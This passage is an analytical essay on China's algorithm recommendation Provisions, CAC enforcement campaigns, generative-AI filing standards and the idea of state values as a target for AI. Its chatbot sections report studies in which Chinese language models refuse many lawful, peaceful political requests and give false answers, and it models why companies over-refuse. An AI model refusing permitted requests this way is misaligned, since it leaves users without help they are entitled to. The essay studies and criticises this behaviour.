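The Cybersecurity Law is the other rule that applies to illegal content. An amended version took effect on 1 January 2026, the first change since the law came into force in 2017, according to the Library of Congress's *China: Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (2026). A company that fails to stop the spread of prohibited information can be fined up to 2 million yuan if it then refuses to correct the problem or if the case is serious. The people directly responsible can be fined up to 200,000 yuan each, according to CTILS's *China's CSL Amendment*. The authorities may also shut down the app, the law firm HSF Kramer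 notes.

Two million yuan is 20 times the maximum fine under Article 31, but the higher fine helps enforce only part of Article 6, because it applies only to information that a statute or State Council regulation prohibits. Neither prohibits ordinary celebrity gossip or a front page with no mainstream content. For these, the CAC has to use departmental rules, which have the same legal rank as the Provisions. The obvious candidate is the Content Ecosystem Rules, which list encouraged and harmful material.

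### The algorithm campaign of 2024–25

Much of the CAC's enforcement happens through Qinglang ("clear and bright") campaigns, in which it picks a problem, gives platforms a few months to correct it and announces the results. The CAC and the other three issuers of the Provisions ran a campaign specifically on algorithms from November 2024 to 14 February 2025. They named five targets: repetitive feeds that create information cocoons, rigged trending lists, algorithms that harm delivery and other platform workers, price discrimination, and a lack of algorithmic services that benefit users.

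The campaign's checklist, which 蔡 goes through item by item, is much more exact than the Provisions. Users must be able to skip the screen that asks for their interests, see the tags the platform uses to choose their content, and press a "not interested" button that reduces similar content. If someone switches recommendation off, the platform must stop recommending at once, keep the app usable and not pester the user with pop-ups to turn it back on. Platforms must also have measures to vary their feeds, such as removing duplicates. Article 12 of the Provisions only encourages such measures.

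The checklist bars platforms from setting different starting prices for the same product. When a customer fails to get a coupon, the platform must give the real reason. 蔡 thinks a platform may still send coupons for baby products only to parents, but that further sorting those parents by income would be a problem.

The rules on trending lists are the most useful for supervision. Platforms must publish the main factors in the ranking, with examples, and keep logs of the time, each topic's rank and the data behind its popularity score. Suppose the logs show a topic with a score of 700 ranked above one with a score of 900. An inspector can then ask who moved it and why, and decide whether this was the manual intervention that Article 11 requires or the manipulation that Article 14 forbids. Outside researchers such as Cui and Kertész, who had to infer interventions on Weibo from the movement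 of hashtags, could use these logs to check for them directly.

None of the checks that 蔡 describes measures how much mainstream content a feed contains. The campaign made user controls and record-keeping testable but left the central value clause as vague as before.

Platforms responded mostly with new settings and disclosures. Dou reports that Xiaohongshu, a lifestyle and shopping app, gave users a tool for adjusting their content preferences and an "Explore More" button for seeing content outside their usual range. Weibo put short explanatory labels on trending topics, and Meituan announced eight changes, including measures against rider fatigue (王, *平台算法从“黑箱”走向透明*, 2025). In August 2025 the Beijing regulator ordered the large platforms under its supervision to publish the principles, aims and workings of their algorithms (MLex, *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to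 disclose algorithm rules*, 2025). Article 16 had required this since March 2022, so the order suggests compliance had been patchy.

On 22 May 2025, the CAC said that the campaign had achieved some results, but that some of the new features were not working well, much recommended content was of low quality, and feeds still fell short of what the public expected. It promised regular inspections. Its criticisms are more believable because the regulator has an interest in reporting success. But Dou's account of the findings includes no measure of what users saw before and after the campaign, so the results could be little more than the addition of new features.

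### The trending-list cases of September 2025

Four months later the CAC took action against five platforms within two weeks. Caixin's *China’s Online Content Crackdown Hits ByteDance and Alibaba Units* (2025) lists them.

| Date | Platform | What the CAC objected to |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September | Xiaohongshu | Celebrity news and trivial topics in prominent positions on the trending list |
| 20 September | Weibo | Too much celebrity content at the top of the list |
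| 20 September | Kuaishou | Celebrity gossip and trivial topics on its lists |
| 23 September | Toutiao | "Harmful information" on the main list, and related topics pinned to the top of pages |
| 23 September | UC Browser | Clusters of topics on extreme and sensitive incidents, including cyberbullying and minors' privacy |

The sanctions were mild. The Beijing regulator summoned Toutiao's responsible managers, set a deadline for correction and told the company to "strictly hold relevant personnel accountable", as Jiang (2025) reports in *China's cyberspace regulator penalizes Toutiao for presenting 'harmful information'*. Xiaohongshu, Weibo and Kuaishou received warnings and similar orders. None of the reports mentions a fine. The demand that companies discipline individuals fits Sheehan's explanation of why the Party distrusted Toutiao's algorithm, since it puts a person back in charge of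 what appears at the top.

In these reports, the CAC objected to gossip rather than to a lack of official content. According to Weibo, media outlets already supplied nearly all the social and current-affairs topics on its trending list, but that did not cover celebrity topics. A platform could apparently get a warning for its celebrity topics even if it did well on news. The reports give no permitted share of celebrity topics, so the other platforms learned that there was a limit without learning what it was.

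Article 11 of the Provisions covers trending lists, yet the CAC appears to have relied on the Content Ecosystem Rules. Li (2025), in *Cyberspace body criticizes platforms for harming online environment*, says the Weibo and Kuaishou cases were based on the content regulations in force since March 2020, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulatory decisions, names the same rules for Xiaohongshu. The likely reason is the split in penalties, since under Article 32 the CAC would have needed another rule to sanction a breach of Article 11 anyway. The CAC may still have drawn on the Provisions, because the Kuaishou notice, in a translation by GMT8 Press (2025), also refers to "other relevant regulations".

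The content rules also fit the Kuaishou case imperfectly. Their list of harmful content includes hyped-up scandal, which covers an actor's affair more clearly than trivial news about the actor. The Kuaishou notice classes both speculation about celebrities' lives and trivial matters as undesirable information. This reading is broad, but the catch-all at the end of the harmful list makes it hard to contest.

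### Cases and rule changes in 2026

The closest thing to a penalty under the Provisions themselves came in March 2026, when the internet regulator in Sanya, a city on Hainan Island, summoned an unnamed company that had offered algorithmic recommendation without a security assessment or a filing. The regulator ordered the company to correct this and file by a deadline. MLex's *China regulator summons Sanya company over algorithm security lapses* (2026) mentions no fine, which is consistent with Article 31, under which a company is fined only if it refuses to comply or the case is grave. The regulator faulted the company for not filing before it offered the service, which is further evidence that officials treat filing as a condition of launch, even though Article 24 gives companies 10 days after launch to file.

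Larger platforms have mostly faced meetings and deadlines. In February 2026 the CAC called in representatives of 19 companies over its trial list of algorithm practices to avoid, according to MLex's *China tightens algorithm oversight of lifestyle platforms with new push* (2026). Xinhua reported that in May the CAC announced the companies' changes and said it would organise special inspections where necessary and penalise serious violations. In April it had announced penalties, including for individuals, over the labelling of AI-generated content. Article 9 of the Provisions also requires such labels, but more detailed rules from 2025 now cover them.

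The Provisions do not seem to have been amended. An April 2026 survey of Chinese AI rules by the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 mentions no amendment. The July 2026 draft of the Management Measures could affect enforcement more than amending the Provisions would, if the final Measures include penalties that can be applied through Article 32 of the Provisions.

### Political priority and official totals

Xi Jinping wants this work to continue. On 28 November 2025 he chaired a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, on governing the "online ecosystem". He asked for more precise and forward-looking methods and a better system of graded supervision, which Article 23 already provides for algorithms. He also wanted platforms to become "spreaders of positive energy", according to CSET's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), a translation of the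 official report. Xi told the session that the Party could not stay in power for long if it failed the test of the internet. Zhuang Rongwen, the CAC's director, quoted the remark a year later in the Party journal *Qiushi*.

In the same article, Zhuang, who also signed the Provisions in 2021, reported that between 2021 and 2025 the authorities ran more than 60 Qinglang campaigns, removed 828 million items of illegal and harmful information and took action against 170 million accounts (translated by Cowhig, 2026). Zhuang concluded that unhealthy tendencies online had been "effectively curbed".

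The totals are large, at about 166 million items a year, but they are weak evidence for that conclusion and even weaker evidence that the Provisions had any effect. They cover every kind of content enforcement, and the first 14 months of the period came before the Provisions took effect. It is also unclear whether a high number means enforcement is working well. The first phase of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse removed about 960,000 items and dealt with 3,700 accounts, according to *互联网法治研究报告（2025年）* (2025), a report from CAICT, a state research institute. By September 2026, a campaign on the same subject had removed 5.61 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The authorities may have become better at finding such content, or there may have been much more of it.

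The CAC's total of removals also doesn't measure changes in how platforms rank content. A platform can delete a million pornographic clips without changing its recommendation model. If it moves a state-media report from fifth place to first, it changes what millions of people see, but the total stays the same because nothing was deleted.

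## What the case shows about state values as a target for AI

Four steps lie between an official value and what appears on a user's phone. Party leaders name the value, regulators decide what it means in practice, companies build a measurable stand-in for it, and software optimises the stand-in. Each step can lose part of the original value.

### The chain of delegation

Party leaders can easily name friendliness as one of the twelve socialist core values. But the twelve have no order of priority, so the list does not determine what a platform should do when two of them conflict.

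Regulators then have to turn the value into something they can supervise. In the September 2025 cases, they objected to celebrity gossip on trending lists. Officials can quickly spot gossip on a list but cannot tell from the list whether it makes people friendlier, so in practice the value is reduced to what they can notice and object to.

Companies need a proxy, something they can measure in place of something they cannot. Weibo uses labels that media outlets attach to their own posts, and a platform could also go by who owns the account. Both proxies are easy to apply, but they depend on a post's source rather than its content, so a dull official notice gets the bonus and a stranger's video about helping a neighbour does not.

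Finally, the software optimises the proxy, and this can backfire even when the company picks exactly the videos it wants. The clearest example is the celebrity bedtime reminders, which increased late-night use.

The chain works better for bounded duties, such as the ban on unreasonable price discrimination. A shopper can look up the same product on two accounts at the same moment and compare the prices. Whoever is charged more has a reason to complain, and a company that charges both accounts the same has complied. Companies can still argue over what "unreasonably" means, but everyone can see the two prices in dispute. The duty to "vigorously disseminate positive energy" has no point at which a company has done enough. A platform that gives 30 percent of its top slots to official content could always give 40 percent, and if it doesn't, no particular user suffers a loss that would prompt a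 complaint.

### From feeds to chatbots

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023, apply a similar target to chatbots and other generative AI. Article 4 requires these services to uphold "core socialist values" (quoted in Pan and Xu, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, 2026). It also prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Under Article 17, services that meet the Provisions' criteria of public opinion properties and social mobilisation must complete a security assessment and an algorithm filing before launch. Article 21 refers to other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, for penalties.

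A value target is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a feed. A platform that is unsure about a post can place it lower in the feed, but a chatbot must either answer a question or avoid it. A chatbot's decisions are also harder for outsiders to check. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that researchers can find and count deleted posts, whereas only the person who asked sees a refusal. The restrictions also apply to everyday tasks such as drafting a letter or translating a leaflet.

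Large models have their own filing track. Pi and colleagues explain that ordinary algorithm filing concerns a service's effects on its users, while large-model filing examines the model itself, including its training data. Companies must also submit their data-labelling rules, blocked-keyword lists and test questions. They then go through rounds of consultation and testing with the local CAC office, a process for which Pi and colleagues find no explicit legal basis. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had completed the registration required before launch, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

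Since 1 November 2025, these companies have also had a national standard to work from, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. Unlike the Provisions, it contains numbers. It is formally a recommended standard, but Pi and colleagues call it the de facto benchmark for large-model filing.

| Item | Minimum |
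|---|---|
| Library of keywords | 10,000, updated weekly |
| Test questions covering all 31 listed risks | 2,000, updated monthly |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500, updated monthly |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500, updated monthly |
| Share of sampled answers free of every listed risk | 90 percent |

The first eight of the 31 risks are classed as content that violates the socialist core values. They include subversion, damage to the national image, separatism, terrorism, obscenity and harmful false information. None of them concerns whether a chatbot promotes official values such as friendliness or prosperity, so an unfriendly chatbot could pass this part of the test by avoiding the prohibited subjects.

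The 90 percent pass mark is also an odd standard for this subject. A model could pass with listed risks in 100 of 1,000 sampled answers, and an answer that insulted a profession would count the same as one that called for separatism. The CAC is unlikely to tolerate 100 separatist answers, so the real standard for political content is probably much stricter than the written one.

The standard's best feature is its set of questions that a model should not refuse. These must cover subjects such as China's political system, history, heroic martyrs, gender and health, so a company can't pass by having its chatbot decline every question about China. But a company that writes its own question bank can choose easy questions. For example, its 20 history questions could all be about Tang dynasty poetry. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, which probably made the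 tests more practical but also gave companies influence over tests they have to pass.

The CAC enforces these rules on chatbots partly through campaigns. Its 2026 campaign against AI misuse targeted false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors. Xinhua reported that the campaign dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps, and that the companies behind the chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot tightened their review of training data and output. The published cases involved cloned faces and voices and sexually explicit AI characters, which would worry regulators in many countries. The 2025 campaign, however, also covered political content. Pan and Xu quote a CAC report that companies including 360 had improved their models' accuracy in blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content".

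### How Chinese language models answer political questions

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally in 100 separate conversations for each model. They took the questions from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages the government had blocked. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The five American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent of the time.

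Some of the answers the Chinese models did give were false. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons technology. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the non-Chinese models.

Two of the study's comparisons suggest that regulation matters. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general weakness in the Chinese models cannot explain all of it. Switching from Chinese to English also changed a model's refusal rate much less than switching from an American model to a Chinese one, whereas the language of the question should matter more if censored Chinese-language training data were the whole explanation. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model released before the Interim Measures took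 effect, also refused least, but it is a single model and its academic origins could explain the difference. Pan and Xu say their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals.

Liu and colleagues tested newer models with a better-controlled experiment. They wrote 216 versions of lawful, non-violent political requests set in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place, changing only the names of the cities and the government between settings. Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86.1 percent of the English requests set in China, 24.0 percent of those set abroad and 28.5 percent of those set in fictional places. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it declined to help and pointed the user to official channels.

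The team also varied whether the user wanted to express an opinion or organise other people, and whether the request supported the government. These are the four Chinese models' refusal rates across all three settings:

| Request | Expressing an opinion | Organising others |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Opposes the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |

The models refused to help organise support for the government more often than they refused to help criticise it. This is odd for a system that is supposed to spread positive energy, but it fits earlier research on Chinese censorship, which found that censors worry more about collective action than about criticism. We would also expect it if a crude proxy, such as "looks like organising", had replaced the value behind it.

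The models can tell the two kinds of request apart. When the researchers asked them in Chinese to classify the requests instead of helping with them, three of the four recognised critical opinions as non-mobilising 95.2 percent of the time. The models therefore refuse more requests than they would need to if the aim were only to block organising. Liu and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: companies' caution about unclear rules, general safety training that also affects political requests, and the content of the training data. The experiment cannot distinguish between these reasons.

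Other evidence makes it harder to attribute everything to regulation. The American models in the same experiment refused 22.9 percent of requests set in China and none of those set abroad. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in *Nature*, found that commercial models described China's institutions and leaders more positively when asked in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese. A government can therefore influence models that it does not regulate by controlling what gets published in its language. Some refusals may not be censorship. The refusal count in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) includes cases where a model says it does not know the politician.

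Regulation very likely explains part of the difference, since the CAC has reported that companies strengthened their political filters during its campaign. None of these studies shows how much of the difference regulation explains. They are also only indirect evidence of the Provisions' effect on feeds, because they tested chatbots, which are covered by separate rules.

### The case for a public target

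The best argument for a public target is that companies already choose values for their feeds. Ranking videos by predicted engagement is one such choice, and users had no vote on that either. A critical commentary in The Diplomat on the 2021 draft still accepted that, without oversight, recommendation algorithms can lead to addiction, misinformation and unfair pricing. It also predicted that most people would never use the controls for turning recommendations off. If that is right, the default feed matters more than the settings menu, and there is a good case for giving someone other than the company a say in that default.

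Supporters also point out that the duties are legally binding, unlike a company's own ethics charter. The Cyberspace Administration of China's commentary of March 2022 praises the Provisions for combining broad principles, such as fairness and good faith in Article 4, with specific prohibitions, such as the one on addictive models in Article 8. It argues that the law must rely partly on ethics while technology is changing quickly and legislators are still working out the rules. This is reasonable for addiction, where researchers can at least measure what happens to users. For mainstream values, relying on ethics means that officials decide later, case by case, what the term means.

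The state can also help people whom the market neglects. Food couriers had little power to change the software that set their delivery times, and it took pressure from regulators to end most fines for lateness. This is the strongest practical evidence for the Provisions, but it supports only the bounded duties. The government could delete the value clauses in Articles 6 and 11 and keep every protection for couriers, children and shoppers.

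Some Chinese scholars would reject that separation. *Algorithmic Governance Through Integrated Communication*, an article in a Chinese university journal, treats the chain of delegation as an achievement. Under Party leadership, the centre plans, regulators supervise, standards bodies fill in the detail and platforms carry out the plan. The article argues that this arrangement combines political, social and technological logics, and that other countries could learn from it how to deal with information cocoons, manipulation and polarisation. A critic could reply that good coordination among these levels does not ensure that they agree with the public.

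### The case against

The Diplomat's commentary calls the value clauses the mark of "a paternalistic and authoritarian state" that wants to prevent any challenge to its control. The CAC defends the rules by saying that government, companies, industry bodies and citizens share governance. But the Provisions give citizens the right to complain and report violations, not to choose the values. The sentence on mainstream values did not change after the public comment period in 2021. Voters also cannot replace the leaders who choose the values, because China does not hold competitive national elections.

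Hardly anyone opposes honesty or friendliness, but people who agree on a word can still disagree about a case. A resident who organises a petition about a polluted river may see it as civic-minded, while a local official may see it as a threat to stability. Under a state-defined target, the official's view prevails. The requests that Chinese models refused in Liu and colleagues' experiment all concerned lawful, peaceful activity, so the refusals harm people who are following the rules.

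Research on censorship suggests that authoritarian rulers tolerate some criticism because it alerts them to corruption and failed policies. Liu and colleagues argue that a model which refuses to help with criticism deprives the government of that information. By this reasoning, an overly broad target can fail even by the standards of the state that set it.

Over-compliance follows from simple incentives. Suppose a company gains 1 unit from answering a harmless question and loses 99 units from answering a forbidden one. If the probability that a question is forbidden is p, refusing is the better choice when

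99 × p > 1 × (1 − p),

which is true whenever p is above 1 percent. The company would then refuse a question that was 98 percent likely to be harmless. If the regulator also charged 10 units for each wrongful refusal, the right-hand side would become 11 × (1 − p) and the threshold would rise to 10 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show why the questions that a model should not refuse are so important. The Provisions have no equivalent for feeds. A platform that buries a harmless video about a flood might breach the ban on using algorithms to block information, but no regulator routinely tests for this.

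The same government sets the target and judges whether companies have met it. This is less of a problem in a dispute over the price of a hotel room, where the government usually has no stake. But when a story about officials covering up a factory accident is trending, the government is deciding whether criticism of itself is harmful. Outsiders cannot see the technical details in the filings, and the authorities may be unable to verify them, so perhaps nobody knows how well a given model meets the target.

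### Other value targets

Researchers and companies have proposed value targets based on law, human rights and public deliberation. These targets differ from the Chinese approach mainly in who sets the values. The difference in who tests compliance is smaller than one might expect.

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments set the outcomes they want, such as a maximum frequency of illegal content online, and license and audit private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. Hadfield and Clark want to fix a "democratic deficit", in which industry bodies make value choices that should belong to accountable public institutions. Clark works at Anthropic, an AI company that such a system could regulate. Because companies might shop around for the most lenient regulator, the proposal relies on government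 licensing and audits.

Anthropic has tried two of the other approaches. Its early "constitution" for its Claude models, a list of principles used in training, drew on sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In a separate experiment, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans how an AI system should behave, and Anthropic trained a model on the resulting principles.

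| Target | Who sets the values | Who can contest them | Who tests compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state values | Party and government | The public, briefly, when the CAC invites comments | Companies, then the CAC |
| Law, through regulatory markets | Elected governments | Voters, legislatures and courts | Licensed private regulators, audited by government |
| Human rights, through a company constitution | The company, drawing on international documents | Outsiders can criticise but have no formal say | The company |
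| Public deliberation | Participants, within a process the company designs | Participants, while the process is open | The company |

A company constitution and the Provisions share the weakness that whoever sets the target also judges the result. Users can switch to another company's chatbot more easily than they can switch governments, but switching gives them no say in the principles. The public experiment gave 1,000 Americans a say, but they cannot speak for users in Brazil or Indonesia, and the company still did the training.

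Regulatory markets most clearly separate setting a target from testing whether it is met, and Hadfield and Clark consider whether the model could extend to China. The model would suit the Provisions' bounded duties well, since a private regulator could check thousands of prices a day for unequal treatment. But the regulator would still have to ask the CAC what counts as mainstream values.
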